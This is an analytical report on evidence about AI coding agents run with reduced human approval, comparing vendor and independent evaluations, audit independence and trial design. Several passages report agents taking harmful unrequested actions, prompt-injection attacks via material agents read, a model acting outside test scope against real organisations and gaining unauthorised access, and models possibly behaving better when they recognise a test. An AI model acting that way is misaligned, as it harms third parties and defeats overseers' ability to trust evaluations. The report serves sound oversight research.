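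On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by malicious instructions hidden in what the agent read. OpenAI built these tests because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions, but it did not ask people to judge the same cases. As a measure of usability, OpenAI reported that Auto-review allowed 99.1% of the actions that users had approved. If users click through prompts as carelessly as OpenAI suspects, some of those actions could be ones that both the users and Auto-review were wrong to approve.

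As with Claude Code, the vendor's results for Codex contrast with those of Yang and colleagues, who found a 93% miss rate. In both cases, the vendor tested recognisable dangers, while the independent researchers tested unstated limits. Trębacz and colleagues don't present Auto-review as a guarantee of security, and they say that testers had found ways to mislead it.

### The same agent with and without a reviewer

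In the April stress test, the agent completed 42 of 128 tasks safely in auto mode and 38 with no approval. Ji and colleagues ran each task once, so the four-task difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack agents through malicious instructions in the material they read, with 720 attempts per model. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against recent Claude models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded with no approval and none in auto mode. Since almost no attacks were left for the classifier to stop, this result is more informative about the models than about auto mode.

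A reviewer can also do better by looking at different evidence, such as a command's effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built an approver that runs each command in a sandbox, judges its effects and reverses them if they are unacceptable. On one benchmark, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with this approver, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. One of the six was Anthropic's auto mode, but it ran with other companies' models as agent and classifier, so the figures don't measure Anthropic's product.

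None of these experiments included a person who approved the agent's actions, so they don't test Anthropic's August claim.

### Does total harm fall?

Anthropic's most direct evidence on harm comes from real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded them for harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

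These are shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode could still have the higher rate of harm across all sessions. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and Anthropic flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones, perhaps because the latter ran longer, there would be 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode. Anthropic would need to publish the total and flagged sessions for each mode to rule this out. Users also chose their mode, and if some followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand, auto mode would look safer than it is.

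The August trial can at least show how much attempts at dangerous actions could increase before auto mode let through more of them than the arrangement it replaced (see table). The number let through is the number attempted multiplied by the share missed.

| Previous arrangement | Share missed before | Break-even growth if the classifier misses 11% | Break-even growth if it misses 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
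| No approval | 100% | 9.1 times | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic's testers | 86% | 7.8 times | 1.6 times |
| A careful reviewer (invented) | 20% | 1.8 times | 0.4 times |

A figure below one means that attempts would have to fall for harm to stay at its old level. The last column assumes that people miss ambiguous actions as often as clear ones, which nobody has measured. For someone who approves prompts without reading them, auto mode would probably reduce total harm unless her agents did several times as much work or most of her work resembled the stress test. For the careful reviewer, auto mode could either reduce or increase total harm.

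Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. If that were the only increase in agent activity, harm per pull request would have to fall by more than 20% for total harm to fall. But an agent that no longer waits for approval may also take more actions per pull request. Anthropic doesn't report how many it takes, so the total increase in activity is uncertain.

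The 25% may also overstate auto mode's effect for a typical user, because these customers chose the mode, and people with many routine tasks to hand over had the most reason to choose it. Anthropic could have learned more from the August change of default by making the change a few weeks early for randomly chosen accounts. It could then have compared completed work and serious incidents between those accounts and the rest, keeping every account in its original group whichever mode it ended up using.

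## Vendor reports and independent assessments

Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions, while outside researchers found that auto mode missed 81%. Both figures can be right because each group chose its own tasks. In a fully independent assessment, the vendor does not control the tasks, data access, analysis or publication. Few evaluations meet all these conditions, so it helps to check each one separately.

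### The parts of independence

Payment is the most discussed threat to an evaluator's independence, since an evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to please the client. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compare AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them a top rating.

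The choice of tasks and baseline can matter just as much. A company that tests only obvious dangers, or compares its product with people who approve prompts without reading them, can get a good result without being dishonest.

Whoever holds the raw data decides what others can recheck. The missing miles in the Autosteer figures became known only because a small research firm sued for the data. The people who judge the outcomes also decide what counts as an error. If publication needs the company's approval, the company can suppress a bad result, or the evaluators may soften it in advance to avoid a dispute.

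An evaluation can be independent in some of these ways and not in others. The last row of the table is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) review that section of the August 2026 report.

| Evaluation | Who chose the tasks or evidence | Who holds the raw data | Who judged the outcome | Could the vendor block publication? |
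|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers | Anthropic | Anthropic and its contractor | Anthropic | Yes |
| The April stress test of auto mode | Outside researchers | Outside researchers | Outside researchers, by a fixed rule | No |
| The insurers' institute on Waymo | The institute | Waymo (mileage), public bodies (crashes) | The institute | No |
| METR's October 2026 review | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Yes |

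METR gave an outside opinion on inside evidence, and even the insurers' institute depended on mileage that Waymo chose to disclose.

### An attempt to grade independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (September 2026), the British academics Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed a protocol that scores audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the agent | Evidence |
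|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model, tools and safeguards | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, some shared tools | Logs that the provider could alter |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs that reveal later tampering |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, plus fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records that the provider could not have fabricated |

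The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, because weakness on any one scale can produce an undeserved good opinion. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 overall if it relied on the agent's own account of its actions.

The second scale matters because auditors increasingly use AI themselves, and an AI auditor may miss the same faults as the agent it checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors, using the formula that discounts repeated runs of one task. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

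They then calculate how many of an agent's missed faults an audit would find. In one example, an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. If each agent misses 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have a cause the two agents share, the second agent catches about 10% of what the first one missed. If the team reports 60% of what its agent catches, the audit reveals only 5.9% of the missed faults. It reveals none of the faults that involve an altered log.

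An outside firm that uses the same AI as the agent does little better, at 8.9% in its worst category of fault. An internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records reaches 51.6%. In this model, hiring an outside firm therefore achieves little if it uses the same AI.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the 90% and the 60% and calculated the 5.9% from them. Varying those two assumptions moves the result between 2.0% and 15.7%. Nobody has measured how often an AI auditor shares an agent's blind spots. The model also leaves out false findings, so an auditor that flagged everything would look perfect, and it has no way for human auditors to find faults themselves.

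For now the protocol is more useful as a checklist than as a score, but it does highlight a common weakness in vendor reports. When Anthropic uses Claude to judge Claude's transcripts, as in its study of agents' autonomy, the result would get at most 1 on the second scale, however honest the staff are.

### Why honest results can differ

Results can depend on the settings of an evaluation as well as its tasks. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same model can score differently depending on whether evaluators use the text it writes or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. An agent's results also depend on its tools, its time limit and the number of attempts it gets. A vendor knows which settings suit its product and will naturally use them, but a customer may use different ones.

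Vendors can also tune a product to the test, even unintentionally. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a classifier on the same 52 dangerous actions. Each version has a true miss rate of 17%, and the versions' mistakes are unrelated. The best-scoring version will typically miss only about four of the 52, or 8%. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, it will miss dangerous actions about twice as often in use as it did on the test.

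Test material sometimes ends up in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Raza and colleagues would discard a benchmark result if contamination reached 40%. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, prevents contamination by keeping its test questions secret (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, 2026). Because the questions are secret, vendors can't tune their models to them, but outsiders also can't check whether they are fair.

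Studies with short follow-up undercount harm that is discovered late. Suppose harmful actions take an average of 60 days to come to light, with exponentially distributed delays. If the agent acts at a steady rate, a 30-day study would record only about 21% of the harmful actions taken during it. Problems with safeguards can take even longer to surface. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its misuse classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

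Unpublished failures distort the record even if every published study is sound. If a company runs ten tests of a change that makes no difference, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show an improvement at the 5% significance level. A reader who sees only that test can't tell that there were nine others.

A vendor and an independent assessor can also agree on results but disagree about their cause. The UK AI Security Institute tested the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off and internet access allowed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)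 reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models recognised that they were being tested. If they did recognise the test, their better behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

### What medicine learned

Medical researchers have studied these problems for decades. In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked (interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions overall. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

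The sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual quality checks, and they more often kept patients and doctors properly unaware of who was getting which treatment. The bias must therefore have come from something those checks don't cover, such as the choice of comparator, dose or results to publish. Some of the difference might also be legitimate, if companies mostly pay for trials of products that already look promising. A vendor's trial of an AI agent can likewise be well run and still produce too favourable a result.

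A closer parallel is an AI model sold by Epic, which makes software for hospital records. The model warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before researchers at the University of Michigan published a large outside test (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The researchers applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

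Epic had reported discrimination of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers found 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. An alert could have made the most difference for septic patients to whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. The model flagged only 183 of these patients, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

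The choice of time window explains much of the gap. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, discrimination rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. But by then staff may already have recognised the illness, so even an accurate alert would be useless. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital first. A single hospital may also not be typical. Even so, a hospital that relied on Epic's figure would have expected much better warnings than Michigan's patients got.

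### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Most vendors of AI agents publish little that outsiders can check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) examined 30 prominent agents. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of them, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23.

Anthropic publishes far more than most vendors. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. It gives several reasons, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

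Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review, which they call "relatively lightweight", solely on the internal version of this report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR states that it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

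Readers of the public report therefore had reason to be more optimistic than the reviewers were. The agreement may also not last, because reassurance that depends on models' limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable.

METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the section on AI systems that automate AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material.

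METR saw internal documents and interviewed staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which was more access than it had for the review of October 2026. METR can influence what a company publishes. METR (2026) found that the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, then issued an updated review to account for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

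METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and METR published the results in October 2026.

All of these reviews concern catastrophic harm. They are the most detailed outside checks on an AI company's safety claims, but they don't show whether a product such as auto mode causes fewer everyday accidents than human approval.

### Evaluators inside the company

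In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" outside evaluators and giving them access similar to employees'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun this work and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

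*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, though it could have vetoed the October review.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also rejects the comparison with banks, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

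That last objection is the hardest to answer. METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that social ties haven't silenced METR, but they don't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major product. METR could not get the top grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's first scale, because that grade requires enforceable access rights.

### What vendors and outsiders can each do

Vendors have the complete logs and can search them on a scale no outsider can match. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access.

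In between, Anthropic found a fourth incident. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only while collecting material for METR. A vendor may find more because an outsider has asked for the records. The case also shows why Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to state what each record covers and leaves out, since even authentic logs can omit the important part. The wider search found nothing else as serious, but it could find only incidents that left signs of internet access and that Claude recognised.

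Vendors can also randomise, as Microsoft did with its phishing agent, while outsiders usually have to compare users who chose their own settings.

Outside evaluators often work with too little time and information. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and set very short deadlines. Evaluators who test a model over the internet normally have to send their questions to the company, which could use them to tune the model. The alternative is to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but companies almost never allow this.

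*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini without Google seeing the questions or AVERI seeing the model. Specialised hardware checked which code was running, but the method still required some trust in Google.

Outside evaluators also make mistakes and have their own interests. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, whose environment was mistakenly connected to the internet after Claude had been told it was offline. Academics benefit from striking findings, and commercial evaluators benefit when evaluation seems necessary. Forum AI, which argues that companies can't credibly judge their own products, itself offers independent evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues call for more independent evaluation and work for organisations that do it.

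### Independent verification organisations

One proposed remedy is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator for each job. Drug companies already pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration to review their trials, but they don't choose the reviewers.

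Evaluators would also have to record their questions and methods before testing, and could not sell advice to the companies they assess. A separate authority would settle disputes over access. If a company withheld essential data, the evaluator could report that there was not enough evidence to decide, so the company could not get a favorable result by refusing access.

Under the proposal, each finding would apply only to the version and use that the evaluators tested. A bank could not rely on a finding about an agent's marketing emails when deciding whether to let the same agent make payments. This would make the findings more accurate but would require many more of them. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary standards and institutions don't yet exist, and that many of the few qualified evaluators are staff or contractors of AI companies.

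### Audit and reporting laws

At least five US states have passed relevant laws. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Connecticut's law creates a pilot programme with up to five approved IVOs, and Virginia's law commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful. The table covers California, New York and Illinois. The rules about auditors come from the same paper, and the reporting deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

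| Law | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Such developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of such models have annual audits by competent, financially independent auditors | Audits from 2028 |
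| California SB 813 | The state approves IVOs, but no company has to use one | Approval by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state | By 2029 |

Only the Illinois law requires an outside audit. That audit covers catastrophic risk, so it is unlikely to show whether a coding agent deletes fewer databases when given more autonomy.

A comparison cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires companies to report near misses or has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. Many small agent errors could therefore add up to serious harm without appearing in any official count.

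Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models. Outside the EU, none legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the public evaluation bodies they found has the power to act on its findings.

For most products, then, buyers will have to question the evidence themselves.

### Questions to ask about a reported result

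- Who could have stopped this result from being published, and what other tests did they run?
- Who chose the tasks, and had they already seen how the product performed on them?
- Is the comparator the arrangement that the buyer uses now?
- Did the test use the version, settings and permissions that the buyer will have?
- How many dangerous actions or harmful outcomes is each percentage based on, and how many independent cases did they come from?
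- Who decided what counted as an error, and did they know which arrangement had produced each case? If an AI model decided, was it from the same family as the agent?
- Does the result describe the agent's output or the final decision after human review?
- How long after each action did anyone look for harm, and which records did they leave out?
- Did total harm fall, or only harm per action?
- Can someone whom the vendor doesn't pay recheck the raw data?
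- What result would have led the publisher to say that the product was less safe?

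## Designing a study that can test the claim

A company that doubts the published results can run its own trial. Refund requests at a large online retailer are well suited to a trial because they are numerous, most have a right answer, and mistakes are seldom catastrophic. Suppose the retailer's agent reads each request, checks the order and proposes a decision, which a human reviewer approves or changes. The retailer is considering letting the agent decide small refunds by itself.

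### Decisions to make before collecting data

The retailer should write down its choices before anyone sees data, so that nobody can later pick the measure that gives the best result.

| Choice | In this trial |
|---|---|
| Claim | Reviewing fewer of the same agent's decisions speeds up refunds without raising harm per request |
| Comparator | A reviewer approves every decision, as now |
| New policy | The agent decides requests up to $100 that raise no fraud warning, and a reviewer approves the rest |
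| Speed | Time from the customer's request to the final decision, including waiting and rework |
| Harm | Share of requests in which the retailer pays over $20 that it doesn't owe, or refuses a refund that it does owe |
| Largest acceptable increase in harm | 0.25 percentage points |

Both groups use the same model, instructions and tools, so only the oversight policy differs. Testing a third level of autonomy, such as an agent that decides everything, would require another group of about the same size.

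The limit in the last row is a business decision. Suppose the new policy saves two minutes of a reviewer's time per request, worth $0.80, and a harmful decision costs $160 on average. The saving would cover 0.5 extra harmful decisions per 100 requests, so a limit of 0.25 percentage points would keep at least half of the saving. The $160 should include what wrongly refused customers lose, because otherwise the retailer would set the limit based only on its own interests.

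### Assigning the policy at random

The retailer should randomly assign reviewers to the two policies. If managers chose, they would probably give the new policy to their best reviewers or easiest requests, creating the same selection effects found in records from ordinary use. Requests must also be assigned to reviewers at random, and each reviewer needs a separate queue. With a shared queue, time saved under the new policy would also shorten waits under the old one, hiding part of the gain.

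Assigning each request to a policy separately would require fewer requests, but every reviewer would then work under both policies, with a workload between the two. The trial could not show whether approving every request tires reviewers, which is one of the main reasons to expect the new policy to work.

Some reviewers will ignore their assignment, for instance by checking small refunds that the agent has already decided. This makes the two policies look more alike than they are. In most trials that is a cautious error because it understates the benefit of the new arrangement, but here it favours the result the retailer hopes for, which is that the two policies are equally safe. The retailer should therefore analyse all reviewers under the policy they were assigned, repeat the analysis with only those who followed it, and trust a favourable result only if both analyses agree.

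### Faster, and not much more harmful

The trial must show that the new policy is faster (a superiority test). It must also rule out an increase in harm larger than 0.25 points (a non-inferiority test, with 0.25 points as the margin).

A very small trial will nearly always find "no significant difference" in harm on an ordinary test, so that finding isn't enough. In a non-inferiority test, the new policy passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase in harm lies below the margin, so a small trial with a wide interval fails. The table shows possible results for a trial whose interval extends 0.15 points either side of the estimate.

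| Observed change in harm rate | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 points | −0.35 to −0.05 | Harm fell |
| 0.00 | −0.15 to +0.15 | Non-inferior, but no evidence that harm fell |
| +0.12 | −0.03 to +0.27 | Inconclusive |
| +0.20 | +0.05 to +0.35 | Harm rose, possibly by more than the margin |

Only the first row supports the full claim that risk falls. Once the policy has passed the non-inferiority test, the retailer can check for that result without correcting for a second test, because both conclusions come from the same interval. Many buyers would be content with the result in the second row, but a vendor could not use it to advertise the product as safer.

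A study that requires a policy to pass both the harm test and the speed test doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. A policy that is too harmful has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the harm test, so it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing both.

### How many requests the trial needs

Let p be the harm rate under both policies, n the number of requests in each group and Δ the margin. If requests are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is √(2p(1 − p)/n). The upper end of the confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors above the observed difference. If the policies are equally harmful, the observed difference will be less than 1.28 standard errors above zero 90% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, the trial therefore needs 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors to fit within the margin, which gives:

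n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p)/Δ²

With a harm rate of 1% and a margin of 0.25 percentage points, n is about 33,300 requests per group. With a rate of 0.1% and a margin of 0.025 points, it is about 336,000. The margin is a quarter of the harm rate in both cases. Any study with that ratio needs about 330 harmful decisions per group, and collecting them takes more requests when harm is rarer.

The formula assumes that the new policy does not change the rate of harm. If the policy reduced that rate from 1% to 0.8%, about 9,300 requests per group would be enough to show non-inferiority. Showing that harm had fallen would take about 46,900 per group.

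Detecting a difference in speed takes far less data than detecting a difference in harmful decisions. Decision times are usually skewed, so analysts compare their logarithms. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms and δ is the difference to detect, the number of independent requests needed per group is n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2σ²/δ². With σ at 1.2, about 610 requests per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in typical decision time. A trial planned around speed alone could therefore produce a convincing speed result but only about six harmful decisions per group, too few for a reliable comparison of harm.

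### Why 33,300 requests are not enough

Requests handled by the same reviewer aren't independent, because some reviewers are more careful than others. With m requests per reviewer and a correlation of ρ between outcomes from the same reviewer, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many requests as it would if outcomes were independent. With 200 requests per reviewer and a correlation of 0.02, that factor is 4.98. The same correction applies to repeated runs of one task.

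| Harm rate | Margin | Requests per group if independent | Requests per group with clustering | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 points | 8,300 | 41,000 | 207 |
| 1% | 0.25 points | 33,300 | 166,000 | 829 |
| 0.1% | 0.025 points | 336,000 | 1.67 million | 8,360 |

Running the trial for longer is a poor substitute for recruiting more reviewers. Each reviewer's requests are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent requests, or 50 here, no matter how many she handles. With 100 reviewers per group, the retailer would have the equivalent of at most 5,000 independent requests per group, well short of the 33,300 it needs. It would need at least 666 reviewers per group, even if the trial ran for years.

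The retailer can reduce the number of outcomes it checks by taking only a random sample of each reviewer's work. With 20 checked requests per reviewer, the factor in the same calculation drops to 1.38. Each group would then need about 2,300 reviewers but only 46,000 checks instead of 166,000.

Most companies don't have that many reviewers. They could pool data with other companies, accept a wider margin, or have every reviewer work under both policies, in random order. With the last option, much of the difference between reviewers cancels out. If outcomes from one reviewer in different periods have a correlation of η, the factor becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη. If η is 0.015 and each reviewer handles 200 requests under each policy, the factor is 1.98 and about 330 reviewers are enough in total. But habits carry over between periods. Someone who has just spent a month approving everything may start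 the next month already tired of it, so the retailer should leave out data from the first week or two after each switch.

### Judging outcomes and stopping early

The people who judge whether a decision was harmful should not know which policy produced it. They should see the customer's request, the order and the final decision, but not the reviewer's name, notes or timestamps. Two people should judge each case separately, and a third should settle disagreements. The judges should wait until banks have returned disputed payments, which can take months, and the wait should be equally long for both groups.

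Careless judging favours the new policy because missed harms make the measured increase smaller. Suppose the true harm rates are 1.0% under the old policy and 1.3% under the new one, an increase that exceeds the margin. If the judges miss 30% of the harmful decisions in both groups, they will record rates of 0.70% and 0.91%, an increase of 0.21 points, which is within the margin. The retailer should therefore include some cases with known answers to measure what share of harmful decisions the judges miss.

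A trial also needs a rule for stopping if the new policy proves dangerous. Testing at the usual 5% level at each of four looks at the data would make the chance of a false alarm too high, about 13%. A common remedy is to stop early only if harm is at least three standard errors higher under the new policy. In the trial with 829 reviewers per group, that means an increase of about 0.46 points after a quarter of the requests, 0.33 after half and 0.27 after three-quarters.

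That rule is too slow for a single severe event. The retailer should also decide in advance which events pause the trial at once, such as the discovery of a phrase that makes the agent pay any customer who uses it. The retailer should not end the trial early because the speed results look good, since the harm test would then have too little data.

### When a full trial is too costly or dangerous

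Four cheaper designs can answer part of the question.

| Design | What happens | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The agent decides but does not act, while people work as usual | How reviewers, customers and fraudsters respond once the agent acts |
| Seeded errors | Reviewers check work that contains known mistakes | How often the agent makes mistakes, and whether real ones are as easy to spot |
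| Stepped rollout | Teams change policy one after another, in random order | Long-term effects, and rare harm if there are few teams |
| Staged release | The company removes review as the agent passes each check | Whether keeping the review would have prevented harm |

**Shadow mode** is the safest design because no customer receives the agent's decision. A person and the agent both decide each request, so differences in difficulty between requests cancel out. The company can calculate what would have happened if it had let the agent decide certain requests. Chatrath and colleagues note that this kind of replay works only when review comes at the end and can't alter the agent's earlier steps. If a reviewer can interrupt or correct an agent partway through a job, the saved run doesn't show what the agent would have done next, so the company has to run or simulate the policy.

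Even with review at the end, a calculation can leave out changes in people's behaviour. Bono's estimate for closing "harmless" emails unread has this weakness. Only 20% of the emails the analysts read were malicious. If they had seen only the emails the agent flagged, 80% would have been malicious, and they might have confirmed the agent's verdicts more readily.

**Seeded errors** need the smallest samples because each one tests the reviewer. About 470 independent errors per group are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 70%. The catch and false alarm rates can then be combined with the agent's error rate from shadow mode to forecast the residual error rate. The retailer must remove each seeded error before it reaches a customer, and should tell reviewers that there will be seeded errors but not when.

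**A stepped rollout** suits a company that has already decided to adopt the new policy. For example, 12 teams might start under the old policy, with three chosen at random to switch at the start of each of the next four months. Every team ends up with the new policy, but until the last month some are still under the old one.

The analysis has to compare teams within the same month. Suppose harm rises from 0.8% in the first month to 1.2% in the fifth because fraud grows before Christmas, and the policy has no effect. Months under the old policy come mostly early and average 0.9%, while months under the new policy come mostly late and average 1.1%. Anyone comparing only these averages would wrongly attribute an increase of 0.2 points, almost the whole margin, to the policy.

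### Sweden's mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial shows that a non-inferiority trial of reduced human review is possible in a field where mistakes can kill. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening in which software scored each mammogram for the risk of cancer. In the software group, two radiologists read only the mammograms with the highest score, and one radiologist read the rest with the software's score available.

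Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025 that there were 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 versus 109,692). Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group.

The study's main safety measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. Counting the cancers found at screening wouldn't show whether the programme missed fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra tumours might never have caused illness. Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results in The Lancet in January 2026, after two years of follow-up.

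| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was just below the margin of 1.20, a 20% increase, so the new arrangement narrowly passed. It passed partly because the AI group had a lower rate than the other group. If the true rates had been equal, a trial with this many interval cancers would have had only about a one in four chance of ruling out a 20% increase. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that interval cancers fell.

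MASAI is the best evidence so far that an organisation can cut human review substantially without reducing safety. It doesn't isolate the effect of the cut, because the radiologists in the AI group also had the software's help. A person still read every mammogram, so the result doesn't justify letting software clear women by itself. MASAI measured the number of readings, not how long women waited for a result, and a 44% cut in readings may not shorten the wait by as much.

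### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has chosen staged release for a system with more autonomy, an agent run by the AI health company Doctronic that renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The agent checks the patient's identity and current prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

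Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. In the third phase, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

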